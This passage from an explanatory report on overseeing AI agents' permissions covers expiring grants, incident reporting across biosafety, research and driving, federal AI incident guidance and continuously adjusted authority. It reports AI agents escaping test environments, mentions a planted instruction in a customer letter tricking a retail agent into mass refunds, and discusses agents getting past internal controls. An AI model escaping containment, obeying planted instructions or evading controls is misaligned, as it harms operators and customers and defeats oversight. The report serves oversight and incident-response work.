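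A traveller also checked each travel payment, so a clean record shows how well the assistant and the traveller did together. The group should therefore count the payments that travellers refused or corrected, because most of those would have gone through if approval hadn't been required. Even that count can mislead, because people approve more readily as they gain experience, so fewer refusals may only mean less careful checking.

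A new model or a different kind of task breaks the assumption that *p* stays the same. Three hundred clean train bookings made with the old model are some reason to expect good work from its successor, but they don't bound its error rate, and they are weak evidence of how well an agent will book flights with several connections. The group should restart the count and rebuild as much of it as possible in rehearsal.

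### When a grant expires

Some changes happen too gradually for any one event to prompt a new review of a row. The assistant might pay five invoices a week in January and fifty by December. With an expiry date, the row comes up for review anyway. Zeltser compares this to the end dates that security teams already put on exceptions to their policies.

The period before a permission expires can depend on the risk, as it does in ethics review. The research group might let permission for live actions without prior approval expire after three months, and other rows that needed a reviewer expire after a year. Rows in the "proceed and log" track need no expiry date, for the same reason that low-risk studies no longer need a yearly review. The NIH draft uses a longer period for a broader permission. An institution's written assurance that it will follow the policy would need NIH's approval and last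 four years.

When a row expires, it should fall back to a stricter setting instead of stopping the work. Payments that were only monitored would then need approval, and payments that already needed approval would go back to staff. Anyone renewing a row should have to write the reason again, or people will renew rows as automatically as they click through prompts.

### Incident reports in the three fields

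An operator who hears of problems elsewhere can tighten the relevant permissions before the same problems occur in its own system. Biosafety, driving automation and ethics review differ in what people must report, how fast they must report it, and who can read the reports.

| Field | What people must report | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories under current NIH rules | Significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses | 30 days; at once for certain exposures | Anyone who makes a freedom of information request |
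| Human research | Unanticipated problems involving risks to subjects or others; serious or continuing breaches | "Prompt" | The board, the institution and the government |
| Automated driving | Crashes with the system in use | Five days if serious | The public, with redactions |

Laboratories must immediately tell NIH about overt exposures at BSL-2 and about overt or potential exposures at BSL-3 and BSL-4, so NIH already learns of some near misses. The draft would require laboratories to report to NIH any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, any escape that could endanger the community, and any breach of the rules, such as work without the committee's approval. An injury at BSL-2 would have to be reported if it called for treatment aimed at the particular pathogen. NIH's comparison gives no deadline for the new reports.

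Institutions would handle lesser incidents themselves but would have to post all incident reports on a public website. A standard template would make the reports easier to compare. Publication lets other laboratories learn from small mistakes, but it may discourage staff from admitting them. A confidential channel for near misses would reduce that problem but make it harder for outsiders to check how an institution responds to them.

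A standing NHTSA order, as amended in June 2025, requires car companies to report crashes in which a driving automation system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash. Serious crashes include those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or injure a pedestrian. The order does not require a report when a robotaxi runs a red light without hitting anything. The 30-second rule is worth copying because it avoids an argument about who was in control at the moment of impact. An operator could likewise log any harm to an account that an AI agent had used in the previous day, whoever seems to be at fault.

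### Incident reports for AI agents

The closest equivalent for AI agents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, though the agencies note that they may also suit those who deploy them. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) links the guidance to a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke out of test environments. Many researchers at the companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes.

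The guidance defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident. The definition covers unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders as well as hacking, and an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation. NSA (2026) described the term more narrowly in its announcement, as actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent. An operator who used that wording might not count a case in which an AI agent got past an internal control without doing damage.

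An action caused by a planted instruction counts as "instructed" under the definition. If a customer's letter tricked the retailer's AI agent into refunding every order, this would not in itself be a control incident, although it could well be a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps developers find out whether a model misbehaved by itself. It matters less for deciding whether to tighten a row, since the money is lost either way, and an operator's own log should include both kinds of incident.

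NIST, NSA and CISA recommend several practices that apply to changing an AI agent's tier. They advise organisations to prepare severity scores, run drills and build ways to stop an agent quickly. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems, which seems wise after Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. Their other recommendations are to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

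According to Johnson, the guidance also calls for executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. That is a good rule for restarting, but a pause might come too late if it had to wait for an executive to be briefed, so staff and software should be able to stop the work before then.

Mandatory reporting is patchier. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most mistakes by a retailer's AI agent would be far too minor to qualify. A US rule on cyber incidents, which isn't specific to AI, would require companies that run critical infrastructure to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to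 finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was due in September but was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

It is also unclear who should report an incident when one company builds the model and another runs it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified. Slides from the workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notification of an authority from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. An operator with no duty to notify anyone can still take part in that exchange.

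### Permissions that change while the agent works

A permission may stop being justified between reviews or before it expires. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, November 2026) proposes that software reassess permissions whenever something relevant changes. A person or organisation sets a ceiling that the AI agent's authority can never exceed. The software then checks which evidence is still valid and applies to present conditions, works out what that evidence supports, and uses the operator's policy to set the agent's current authority within the ceiling.

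Suppose tests showed that an AI agent trades shares safely in calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the tests don't cover those conditions. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval or let it only make recommendations, even though the model and its credentials haven't changed. The software can restore the agent's authority once there is evidence that applies to the current conditions.

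The system also blocks queued orders that were approved under an earlier version of the agent's authority. Each version has a number, and the software records the current number on every order it approves. If an order approved under version 41 is still waiting when the authority changes to version 42, a checkpoint rejects it, and it needs fresh approval. Without this check, the research group's assistant could send a payment on Wednesday under a limit that the office manager had cut on Tuesday.

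A person has already approved every permission below the ceiling, so automatic loosening below it is mostly consistent with the rule that loosening needs more approval. Software can reasonably restore a permission when a brief outage ends. After an incident, a person should lower the ceiling so that the software cannot restore the old permission without a new decision.

Shajari has so far tested the system only in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests checked that it refuses actions by default, reduces and restores authority as the evidence changes, ignores irrelevant changes and rejects outdated orders. They show that the software can follow its rules in those scenarios, but not that the rules would prevent harm in a real market. Shajari claims no such guarantee for other fields. The method also depends on someone declaring in advance which evidence rests on which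 conditions. If nobody had recorded that the invoice row relied on the bank's one-hour delay, the software would not tighten the row when the delay disappeared.
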